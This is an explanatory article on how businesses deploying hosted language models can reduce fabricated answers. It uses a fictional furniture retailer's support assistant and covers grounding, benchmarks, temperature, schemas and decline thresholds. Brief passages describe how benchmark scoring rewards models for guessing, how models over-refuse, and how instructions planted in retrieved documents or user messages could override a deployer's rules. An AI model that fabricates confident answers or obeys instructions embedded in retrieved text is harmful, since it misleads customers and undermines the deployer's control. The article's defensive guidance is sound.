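# How deployers can configure hosted language models to limit fabricated output

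## What a deployer can set, and what counts as fabricated output

A hosted language model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and customers reach it over a network interface. Many businesses build assistants on hosted models. For example, a shop or an insurer sends each customer's question to the model with instructions and documents, then shows the customer the reply. The company that develops the model is the provider, and the business that offers the assistant to customers or staff is the deployer. A deployer cannot change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what the model writes.

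Language models sometimes produce specific statements that read as fact but are false or have no basis in the material the models were given. These statements are called fabricated output or, more commonly, hallucinations. A deployer can choose the model, write the instructions, supply the documents, decide when the assistant should decline to answer, and check answers before customers see them, but it cannot train the tendency away. These controls act at different stages, and none works on every kind of error.

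The example here is an invented furniture retailer whose support assistant gets 10,000 questions a month. The retailer's documents (returns policy, delivery terms, product sheets) answer 9,200 of them but not the other 800. Most wrong guesses about those 800, such as telling a customer that a varnish resists red wine when it doesn't, would do little harm. But if the assistant told a customer about a refund right that the retailer never granted, the retailer might have to pay, as Air Canada did over its chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

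### The path of a request

Suppose a customer writes: "I've had my sofa for six weeks and the colour doesn't suit the room. Can I return it?" The retailer accepts such returns for 30 days after delivery, so the right answer is no.

The message first reaches the retailer's own software, which adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each user's message. The retailer writes the whole prompt. *Customer support agent*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows instructions for such an assistant that include an identity, facts about the company, four or five sample exchanges, and a list of guardrails, one of which forbids promises that the assistant has no authority to make.

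OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. From highest to lowest, the order is OpenAI's fixed rules, its system-level rules, the instructions of the "developer" (here, the deployer), the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone can override. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. Anthropic's sample code puts only the assistant's identity in the system prompt and sends the company facts and guardrails as an opening user message. On a model that follows OpenAI's ranking, a guardrail in that message would have no more authority than the customer's next message, so a customer might override it by contradicting it.

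Next the software searches the retailer's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the request. This is called retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retailer controls which documents the search covers, how current they are and how many passages are added. Live facts, such as the sofa's delivery date, come from a lookup in the order system. Under OpenAI's ranking, retrieved and looked-up text has no authority, so the model should use it as information and ignore any instructions in it unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them force. If the returns manual contains an instruction for staff to waive the deadline for unhappy customers, the model should not follow it. Rules that the retailer wants the assistant to follow belong in the system prompt.

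Once the request reaches the model, the retailer controls only which model it uses and a few settings for each request, such as how much effort the model spends before it answers. The provider alone controls the training data, the training and the weights. It may also add text that the deployer never sees. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to insert system messages that developers may not know about, and some of its models write hidden reasoning that developers receive in summary at most. A retailer investigating an invented refund right can therefore have the prompt, the passages and the reply but still lack any inserted messages or the full reasoning that preceded the reply.

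OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, which gives deployers some protection without their having to ask for it. The post also says that production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a deployer should treat the default as a design goal.

The retailer regains full control when its software receives the reply. It can show the text unchanged, block it, or pass the conversation to a person. Before deciding, it can run a grounding check, a separate program that scores whether the supplied passages support the answer. Anthropic suggests that a support assistant should typically settle 70 to 80% of inquiries without human help. That would leave the retailer's staff with 2,000 to 3,000 conversations a month, enough to include all 800 questions that the documents do not answer. The guide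 also sets a target of 95% for recognising when a conversation needs a person. If the retailer wanted all 800 to reach a person, an assistant that exactly met this target would still fail to hand over about 40.

### Factual errors and ungrounded answers

An answer can fail in two ways that are easy to run together. A factual error is wrong about the world, whatever the documents contain. An ungrounded answer lacks support in the supplied documents, and may happen to be true. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI research tools sold to American lawyers, scored correctness and groundedness separately for this reason. The sofa question gives four combinations:

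| Reply to the customer | What stands behind it | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, returns close 30 days after delivery." | The current returns page, which gives 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| "No, returns close 30 days after delivery." | Nothing relevant: the search found only the delivery terms, and 30 days is a common period in shops | Yes | No |
| "Yes, you have 60 days," with a link to a returns page | A real page, either misread or out of date | No | Apparently |
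| "Yes, first-time buyers have 90 days." | Nothing | No | No |

The lucky guess does no harm today, but the model will keep producing "30 days" after the retailer changes its policy to 14. Nobody reading the transcripts could tell the guess from the well-founded answer.

A false claim with a link to a source can come from two different faults. The model may misreport the page, writing 60 days where the page gives 30, or the search may return last year's page, which did give 60, and the model may copy it accurately. Computer scientists usually call the accurate copy grounded because it matches the documents supplied, whether or not they are correct. *Hallucination-Free?* calls an answer grounded only if it rests on law that actually governs the question. The definition affects what a vendor can claim. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI tool.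 When the researchers asked the tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real, correctly linked case that a different judge had written. The citation existed, so the advertisement was true on the narrowest reading. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the source and understand it to notice the mistake. A deployer who reads a low hallucination rate in a vendor's brochure should ask which of these definitions the vendor used.

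A control can therefore remove one kind of fabrication and leave the other untouched. A grounding check compares the reply with the passages. If it works, it stops the invented 90 days and the misread page. It also stops the lucky guess, so one customer loses a correct answer. It passes the faithful copy of last year's policy because the reply matches the passage. Deleting the old page fixes that error but does nothing about the 90 days. Instructing the model to answer only from the documents, like the grounding check, doesn't prevent errors copied from an outdated page. With a model that has better general knowledge, more of the unsupported answers are true, so fewer customers hear something false, but the share of answers supported by a document stays the same.

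### Why models guess

The 90-day reply is the strange one because no document mentions 90 days and the model could have written that it had no answer. Permitting a model to say it has no answer does not always prevent fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

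This group's explanation has become the standard theoretical account. Its fullest version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026). One part of the argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The paper shows that a model fitted to this text will produce errors even if the text contains none.

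The proof goes through a simpler task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random, and sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every statement: call a statement valid if its probability exceeds a cut-off, and invalid otherwise. Now suppose the model sorts badly. Then it is giving high probability to false statements, or too little to true ones. Since it writes by drawing from those same probabilities, it will write falsehoods too. In symbols,

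error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training distribution that those statements really make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

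A birthday example shows where the 2 in the formula comes from. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model will confuse the true date with a false one half the time. Doubling that error rate gives one, so the formula predicts that nearly every date the model writes for that person will be wrong. This matches the result of blind guessing, which is wrong 364 times in 365. The correction |V|/|E| is tiny here because there are only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates.

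Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out. The share of items that appear exactly once in the sample approximates the chance that the next item drawn will be one the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, a pretrained model's fabrication rate should be at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate the rate and need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. National capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

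Experiments support the direction of the effect, but not a fixed ratio. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They found the same positive relation in language models they fine-tuned on invented-style biographies, but the coefficients varied with the type of model and the data. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut fabrication by up to 40%, though only whoever trains the model can use this remedy. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate about concepts that are rarer in their training text.

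A furniture retailer's own rules are among the rarer facts. Its return period may appear on only a few web pages, and its unwritten practice on none, while other shops' return periods are common online. A model without the right document can therefore write a return period that sounds normal but isn't in any of this retailer's policies.

The bound describes models straight after pretraining, and later training can break the calibration it depends on. Rare facts also don't explain all fabrication. Invented references have been one of the best-known kinds, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training text, on authors' web pages and in other works' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database does.

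Later stages of training remove many of these errors, but not all. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the remaining errors to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero, even at 1 in 365. Only one of the ten influential tests examined in the paper gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing fabrications.

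Two OpenAI models show how far such a score can mislead a buyer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A model that declined every question would score higher than both, at zero. These are deliberately hard questions put to small models without documents, so the rates are a poor guide to performance on a support desk. But the retailer has a similar problem, because an accuracy score doesn't show the errors that cost it money.

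The mathematics is sound, and it proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under accuracy scoring. It does not measure how much of any commercial model's guessing comes from that incentive, and three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in attributing the problem to tests used across the field. The experiments do show the incentive's effect. When four leading models had to answer each question twice and decline if their answers disagreed, both errors and accuracy fell, which gives a developer seeking a higher accuracy score a reason to leave the safeguard out.

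None of this makes fabrication inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a trivial system that never fabricates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise returns "I don't know". This would make it less useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, adds that a small model can recognise its limits more easily than a large one. For example, a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

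Supplying documents through retrieval reduces fabrication, but a model whose training rewarded guessing still tends to guess when the search finds nothing. The retailer's search finds nothing for 800 questions a month. On those, the model should decline to answer or pass the customer to a person, and the retailer has to set this up. On the other 9,200, the same caution can do harm, because every unnecessary refusal sends away a customer whose answer was in the documents.

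## Choosing the model and its request settings

The choice of model affects fabrication even before the retailer writes any instructions or supplies any documents. In tests from autumn 2026, one leading model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and another guessed on 4%. The retailer also chooses settings for each request, such as how long the model reasons and what form the reply takes. The evidence that these settings reduce fabrication is much weaker, and some of them can cause fabrication if chosen carelessly.

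### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

Those two figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models independently of their providers, runs on most major releases. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name. The model receives no documents and cannot search the web. Its instructions ask for the answer alone and add that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the firm calculates

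hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the formula, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. It means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, and otherwise declined or gave a partial answer. The share of all questions that receive a wrong answer also depends on accuracy, which is the share answered correctly:

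wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

At 60% accuracy, 40 questions in a hundred go without a correct answer. The rate decides how many of those 40 become false statements:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if accuracy were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 23.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 |

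The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. The other three figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier.

The models do not really share an accuracy of 60%. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. For Opus 5.5 the accuracy follows from the test's overall score, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per hundred questions. Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%, so its accuracy *a* satisfies *a* − 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.48, which gives about 65%. The full outcomes per hundred questions are then roughly these:

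| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Argon achieved its 4% rate by leaving half the questions without a full answer. Which of the three suits a deployer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns none, Opus 5.5 scores highest only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.6 points. Carbon scores highest from there up to about 4 points, and Argon above that. A retailer that might have to honour an invented refund right would probably do best with Argon for questions about refunds and Carbon for questions about varnish.

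Availability can decide the choice of model. In late October Google offered Carbon and Argon only to selected users. Its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, went on general sale on 18 November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon had the lowest hallucination rate yet in Google's internal tests with Antigravity, its coding tool. This is the provider's own claim about programming work, so the retailer should not treat it as a hallucination rate for customer support.

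Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%. Artificial Analysis (2026) then revised the question set in October, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones, and correcting ambiguous or wrong ones. On the new set, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Flawed questions may explain part of Argon's drop. A model that answers only when it is sure makes few real mistakes, so questions with a wrong answer key would account for a large share of its recorded errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, all private, so providers cannot train on them.

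### When caution becomes over-refusal

A model could reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%. It belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and would be a poor choice for factual knowledge.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to answer and how often they fabricate. The study drew subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million entries, and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each subject that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, the facts were occupation, place of birth and children. Each model answered 1,500 questions at its default settings, without documents. Software first compared each reply with a description of the subject to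 check that the model was writing about the right thing, then checked the three facts.

| Model | Questions declined | Attempted answers that missed the subject | Requested facts wrong or missing in the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |

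GPT-oss-20b declined more often than any other model, yet half of the answers it attempted still missed the subject, so it was not declining the right questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were about equally reliable when they answered, but GPT-5 declined a fifth as often as GPT-5-mini because it had more knowledge. When two models have equal knowledge, declining does prevent errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of subjects adequately. On the rest, Llama often declined while Gemma almost always answered, and as a result Llama missed the subject on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 59%.

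The headline score doesn't show these differences. Robertson and colleagues award one point out of three for declining, so a model that declined everything would score about 33% before their adjustment for difficulty. GPT-oss-20b scored 29%. The automatic checks agree with human judges only 79% of the time on the subject and 88% on the facts. The last column also counts an omitted fact as an error, even though the model asserted nothing false.

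These were models from 2025 or earlier, answering questions about often obscure subjects from memory. A support assistant with the right returns page in front of it should decline far less often, but the retailer still needs both numbers for any model it considers. If no model could correctly answer the 800 monthly questions that the documents leave open, and the AA-Omniscience rates carried over, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give 472 wrong answers a month and one with Argon's rate would give 32. The more cautious model would prevent 440 wrong answers, but if it also declined an extra 4.8% of the 9,200 questions that the documents do answer, about 440 customers would miss out on a reply that could have been correct.

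Neither test shows how large that second group would be for a furniture shop. A good average also doesn't guarantee a good result in a particular field. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led on law, GPT-5.1 on business and Grok 4 on health. The retailer can use public figures to draw up a shortlist, then run its own questions through each model on it.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws one token at random. The temperature, *T*, changes how strongly the draw favours the high scores:

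probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Lowering the temperature makes the output follow the model's own ranking of tokens more closely, but that ranking may be wrong. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the search for its returns policy found nothing. At temperature 1, the model would write "60 days" with a probability of 50%, "30 days" with 40% and "14 days" with 10% (if each period is a single token). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 60%, 38% and 2%. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so every customer reads "60 days", and the share of correct replies is zero, compared with 40% at temperature 1. If the model had ranked "30 days" first, lowering the temperature to zero would have made every reply correct.

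Models can still fabricate facts when the temperature is set to zero. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked roughly thirty models for his own biography, setting the temperature to zero on every model that supported it, and counted the false statements by hand. Thirteen models made none, but GPT-4 made at least seven, including a wrong birth date and wrong universities. The test covers only one question about one person. It also doesn't measure how temperature affects fabrication, because Monperrus did not compare the same model at two temperatures.

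Setting the temperature to zero can also hide signs that a model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person, which showed that it was guessing. At temperature zero, it would probably have repeated one wrong date. A deployer who plans to detect guesses by asking twice therefore needs a temperature above zero. Zero is still useful for debugging because a repeatable fault is easier to trace, although rounding differences on the provider's servers can still change an occasional reply. Some models do not accept a temperature setting at all, and the retailer loses little protection against fabrication by leaving those at their default.

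### Reasoning effort

The effort setting controls how much hidden reasoning a model writes before it replies. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, has four levels, from low to "xhigh". More reasoning should help with questions that take several steps, such as the sofa question, where the model has to find the delivery date, add 30 days and compare the result with today's date. But reasoning cannot supply a return period that the model never learned and that is missing from the search results.

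Published results suggest that the highest effort settings add little factual reliability. On Artificial Analysis' results page in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 overall on AA-Omniscience at high effort and 43 at xhigh, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of questions correctly at xhigh and 67% at max. By contrast, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort cut the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These effort comparisons cover only the top of the range, so low effort may do worse.

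Extra effort may even hurt when a model works from a document. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 tasks in which a model answers from a long PDF and gets credit only if it meets every criterion. With only 100 tasks, chance could account for part of that gap, but the result gives the retailer no reason to assume that the most expensive setting is the safest.

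GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort across the firm's general battery of tests, where tasks are much longer than a support reply. The guess rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are for maximum effort, so they may not hold for a retailer that chooses low effort to save money.

### Length limits

A limit on output tokens cuts the reply off at that length but does not make the model plan a shorter answer. If the reply "Yes, you can return the sofa, provided that we delivered it within the last 30 days" is cut after "sofa", the missing condition turns a true statement into a false promise. On many interfaces hidden reasoning counts towards the same limit, so high effort with a tight limit can leave little room for the answer. The retailer should set the limit well above the length it expects, ask for brevity in the instructions, and have its software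 discard any reply that the interface marks as cut short.

Shorter replies probably help, because each extra fact is another chance to be wrong. In KGHaluBench, GPT-5 got about 24% of the requested facts wrong or left them out. If those errors were independent, only 44% of replies covering three facts would be right on all three (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). Monperrus found that the longest biography, from GPT-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, and had at least ten false statements, while the shortest had none. Since these are different models, the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of knowledge. Still, a customer who asks whether a sofa is returnable doesn't need a paragraph on the history of the returns policy, which would also give them more to check.

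### Output schemas

The retailer's software often needs data instead of prose. For example, it might need the return deadline as a date to display a countdown in the customer's account. An output schema specifies which fields the reply must contain and what type of value each may hold. In strict implementations, the provider's software rules out any token that would break the schema before the model draws the next one, so the reply is certain to have the right form.

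Forcing output to match a schema can also cause fabrication. If the schema requires a `return_deadline` field and accepts only a date, the model cannot write "I don't know", because the software has removed every token that could begin it. The model must produce a date even when neither the documents nor the order system contains one. That date looks like a value from a database, and nothing in it marks it as a guess for the program that receives it.

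The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a sample reply to a question about who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must count this as declining to answer. An output schema with a single required field for a name would force the model to pick one of them, with no way to express its doubt.

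The remedy is to let the field be empty. In JSON Schema notation, the retailer would write `"type": ["string", "null"]` instead of `"type": "string"`, where null means no value. It can also add a required field, `status`, with the permitted values "answered", "not in documents" and "needs a person", so that declining is as easy to express as answering. Lists of categories similarly need an "other" option. If the only permitted reasons for a return are "damaged", "late" and "wrong item", the model has to record a false reason for a customer who dislikes the colour. Allowing null lets the model decline, but whether it does so depends on the model and its instructions. The retailer's software also has to handle the empty value, for instance by passing the conversation to a person.

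### Built-in web search

Some providers offer web search as a request option. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Neon can retrieve information from Google Search and Google Maps and use it to check facts. The AA-Omniscience rates describe models without search, but a model that can look up whether a varnish resists red wine may no longer need to guess.

A model's knowledge and caution still matter when it can search. Jackson and colleagues note that a model needs some knowledge of the terms in a question to search well, and that a model that misjudges what it can answer may not use search when it needs to. They suggest that a model with modest knowledge and a low guess rate may work well with search, because it can identify when to look things up. They give the example of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a guess rate of 26%. They did not test this suggestion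 with search turned on.

An open web search is risky for questions about the retailer's own policies because it may return another shop's terms, an old copy of the retailer's page, or a voucher site's false claim that first-time buyers have 90 days to return a sofa. The 90-day claim, which had no source before, would then have one, and a grounding check would pass it. The retailer can turn the search off for questions about orders, returns and refunds, which its own documents should answer, and allow it for general questions about materials and care. If the interface can restrict the search to named websites, the retailer can list those of the manufacturers whose products it sells.

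### Pinning the model version

A deployer selects a model by putting its name in the request. Some names identify one fixed version, usually by a date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". Using a fixed name is called pinning. Other names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version, such as "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest". With an alias, an assistant's behavior can change even if the deployer has changed nothing.

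The reason to pin a model version is that newer models do not reliably fabricate less. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% on the current AA-Omniscience questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a rate of 59%. On the same assumptions as before, that change would add 72 wrong answers a month across the retailer's 800 open questions. Moving from Gemini 4 Argon to the more capable Carbon would raise accuracy from 48% to 58%, but it would also raise the share of questions answered wrongly from about 2% to nearly 5%. A newer model may also leave out more key facts, such as the condition on a refund, which misleads customers as much as fabrication does. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software code because, Artificial Analysis found, it was more likely to omit key facts.

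Upgrading can also bring a large improvement, such as the fall from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a deployer that pins a version should still try new ones. It may have little time to do so. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, and Google released four models in seven weeks. Providers eventually retire old versions, and they can change the messages they insert around a request even when the model name stays fixed. Until the provider withdraws the version, pinning lets the retailer decide when to switch and gives it time to retest the assistant before customers use the new model.

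## Telling the model when to decline

After picking a model, the retailer has to decide how confident the assistant should be before it answers. The retailer can calculate the right confidence threshold for each kind of question, such as those about varnish or refunds, and write it into the system prompt. However, models follow such instructions imperfectly, and an instruction can also be too strict.

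### The answer threshold

Let *V* be the value of a correct answer, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *D* the cost of declining. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and declining is worth −*D*. Answering is the better choice when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > −*D*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the answer threshold:

*p* > (*C* − *D*) / (*V* + *C*)

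Suppose a correct answer saves the retailer $4 of staff time and a wrong answer costs it $36 on average. Most wrong answers do little harm, but a few lead to refunds the retailer never meant to give. When the assistant declines, staff take the question, as they would have without it, so *D* is zero. The threshold is then 36/40, or 0.90.

Customers may dislike waiting for a person, though. If each hand-off costs the retailer $2 of goodwill, the threshold drops to 34/40, or 0.85, so an answer with an 88% chance of being right becomes worth giving. Such an answer loses $0.80 on average (0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 36), which is worse than a free hand-off but better than one that costs $2.

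The $36 is an average over very different questions. If hand-offs are free, a $4 cost for a wrong answer about varnish gives a threshold of 0.50, and a $196 cost for a wrong answer about refund rights gives a threshold of 0.98. If declining costs as much as a wrong answer, as it might when a customer wants help choosing a cushion, the threshold is zero and the assistant should always answer.

Researchers usually score a correct answer as one point and declining as zero. With a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer, the threshold is then *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for 3 and 0.90 for 9. The retailer's case with free hand-offs has a penalty of 9, because a wrong answer loses $36 and a correct one gains $4. When a hand-off costs $2, a correct answer is $6 better than declining and a wrong one is $34 worse, so the penalty is 34/6, or about 5.7. Penalising errors to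 control how often a system declines is an old idea, which Kalai and colleagues trace to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Most models answer without any information about how heavily an error would count. Kalai and colleagues tested whether providing it helps. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, first with no instructions and then with a scoring rule attached to each question, which gave partial credit for declining. Half credit, for example, creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, because under either rule guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The net scores below are the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

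| Model | Correct, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Without an instruction on when to decline, GPT-5 got 49% of the questions right and 44% wrong. Adding that instruction raised its net score by 0.13, Grok 4's by 0.20, and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 0.03. The scores rose further, to between 0.17 and 0.55, when the models also had to answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed.

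The models scored lower when the penalty for errors was higher. They generally declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so declining every question would have scored higher. A penalty of 9 matches the retailer's ratio of $36 to $4. These were hard questions that the models answered from memory, and newer models may respond better. Still, the retailer can't assume that a model told to use a 90% threshold will actually apply it.

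Instructions can also make a model decline less often, and this effect can be much larger. Without instructions, GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt gave credit only for correct answers and instructed the model to guess if unsure, it declined 1.5% and got 76.7% wrong. Its share of correct answers rose by less than six percentage points, so each extra correct answer came with almost ten extra errors. o4-mini's results hardly changed because it was already guessing on nearly every question.

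A deployer can tell the model to guess without meaning to. The instruction "Always give the customer an answer" does this, and a prompt copied from another kind of product might too. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its current models, includes sample prompts that tell the model to make reasonable assumptions, state them and carry on, and to avoid partial answers. OpenAI intends these for long tasks such as programming, where a wrong assumption is often easy to reverse. In a customer support prompt, the same lines could lead the model to assume a return period.

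### A weak and a strong system prompt

Here is a prompt that a busy retailer might write:

> You are a friendly expert on our furniture. Always give the customer a complete and confident answer. Never guess and never make anything up.

When the documents don't contain the answer, the second sentence conflicts with the third. Nothing in the prompt tells the model where its facts should come from or what to write when it has none. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates*, a collection of sample instructions for models on the company's cloud, names this last gap as a likely cause when a model invents facts while answering from sources. A stronger prompt fills it:

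> You answer customers' questions about this shop's orders, delivery, returns and products. Decline anything else. Take facts about our policies, prices and products only from the passages and order data that come with the question. You may calculate and draw conclusions from them, such as adding the return period to the delivery date. A correct answer earns 4 points, a wrong answer loses 36 and declining loses 2, so answer only if you are more than 85% sure. On refunds and guarantees, answer only if a passage states the rule. If a question has two meanings with different answers, ask one short question. If the passages contradict each other, treat the answer as missing. If they answer part of the question, answer that part and decline the rest. To decline, set the status to "not in documents" and write: "I can't confirm that from our documents. I've passed your question to a colleague, who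 will email you within one working day." Do not add a guess. If no passage mentions a student discount, decline rather than tell the customer that we don't offer one. If a customer wants to return a sofa, the passages allow 30 days and the order data show delivery 42 days ago, explain that the deadline has passed and give its date. If a customer asks whether a varnish resists red wine and the product sheet doesn't mention wine, decline.

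The opening paragraphs restrict the scope and the sources. Microsoft's template likewise makes the supplied documents the only source of facts, and Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends telling the model not to use its general knowledge. The permission to calculate guards against a side effect of such rules. According to Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, a blanket "do not infer" or "do not guess" can make a model fail at basic logic or arithmetic. In its example, adding "Do not infer" to a question about a company's profit could stop the model from subtracting costs from revenue. The guide's improved version allows calculations and deductions but bars outside information. Without that permission, the assistant might decline the sofa question because no document says outright that the sofa can't be returned.

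Explicit permission to decline is easy to add to a prompt. Anthropic claims in its guide that it can "drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. It also helps to specify the exact wording the model should use when it declines. Microsoft's *Safety system messages* includes a sample prompt for an electronics shop, with a fixed sentence for unknown answers and a support address for the customer to contact. A fixed sentence is easy for software to recognise and for staff to count. The retailer's version also tells the customer that a colleague has the question, so for this to be true, the retailer's software has to create the ticket whenever the status is "not in documents".

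The instruction "Do not add a guess" addresses replies that decline and then answer anyway, such as "I can't confirm that, but returns are usually 60 days." A customer would probably remember the 60 days despite the caveat. *MARO* (2026), which compares systems for answering questions about Korean policy reports, puts these hedged replies in their own category because most tests count only full answers and full refusals.

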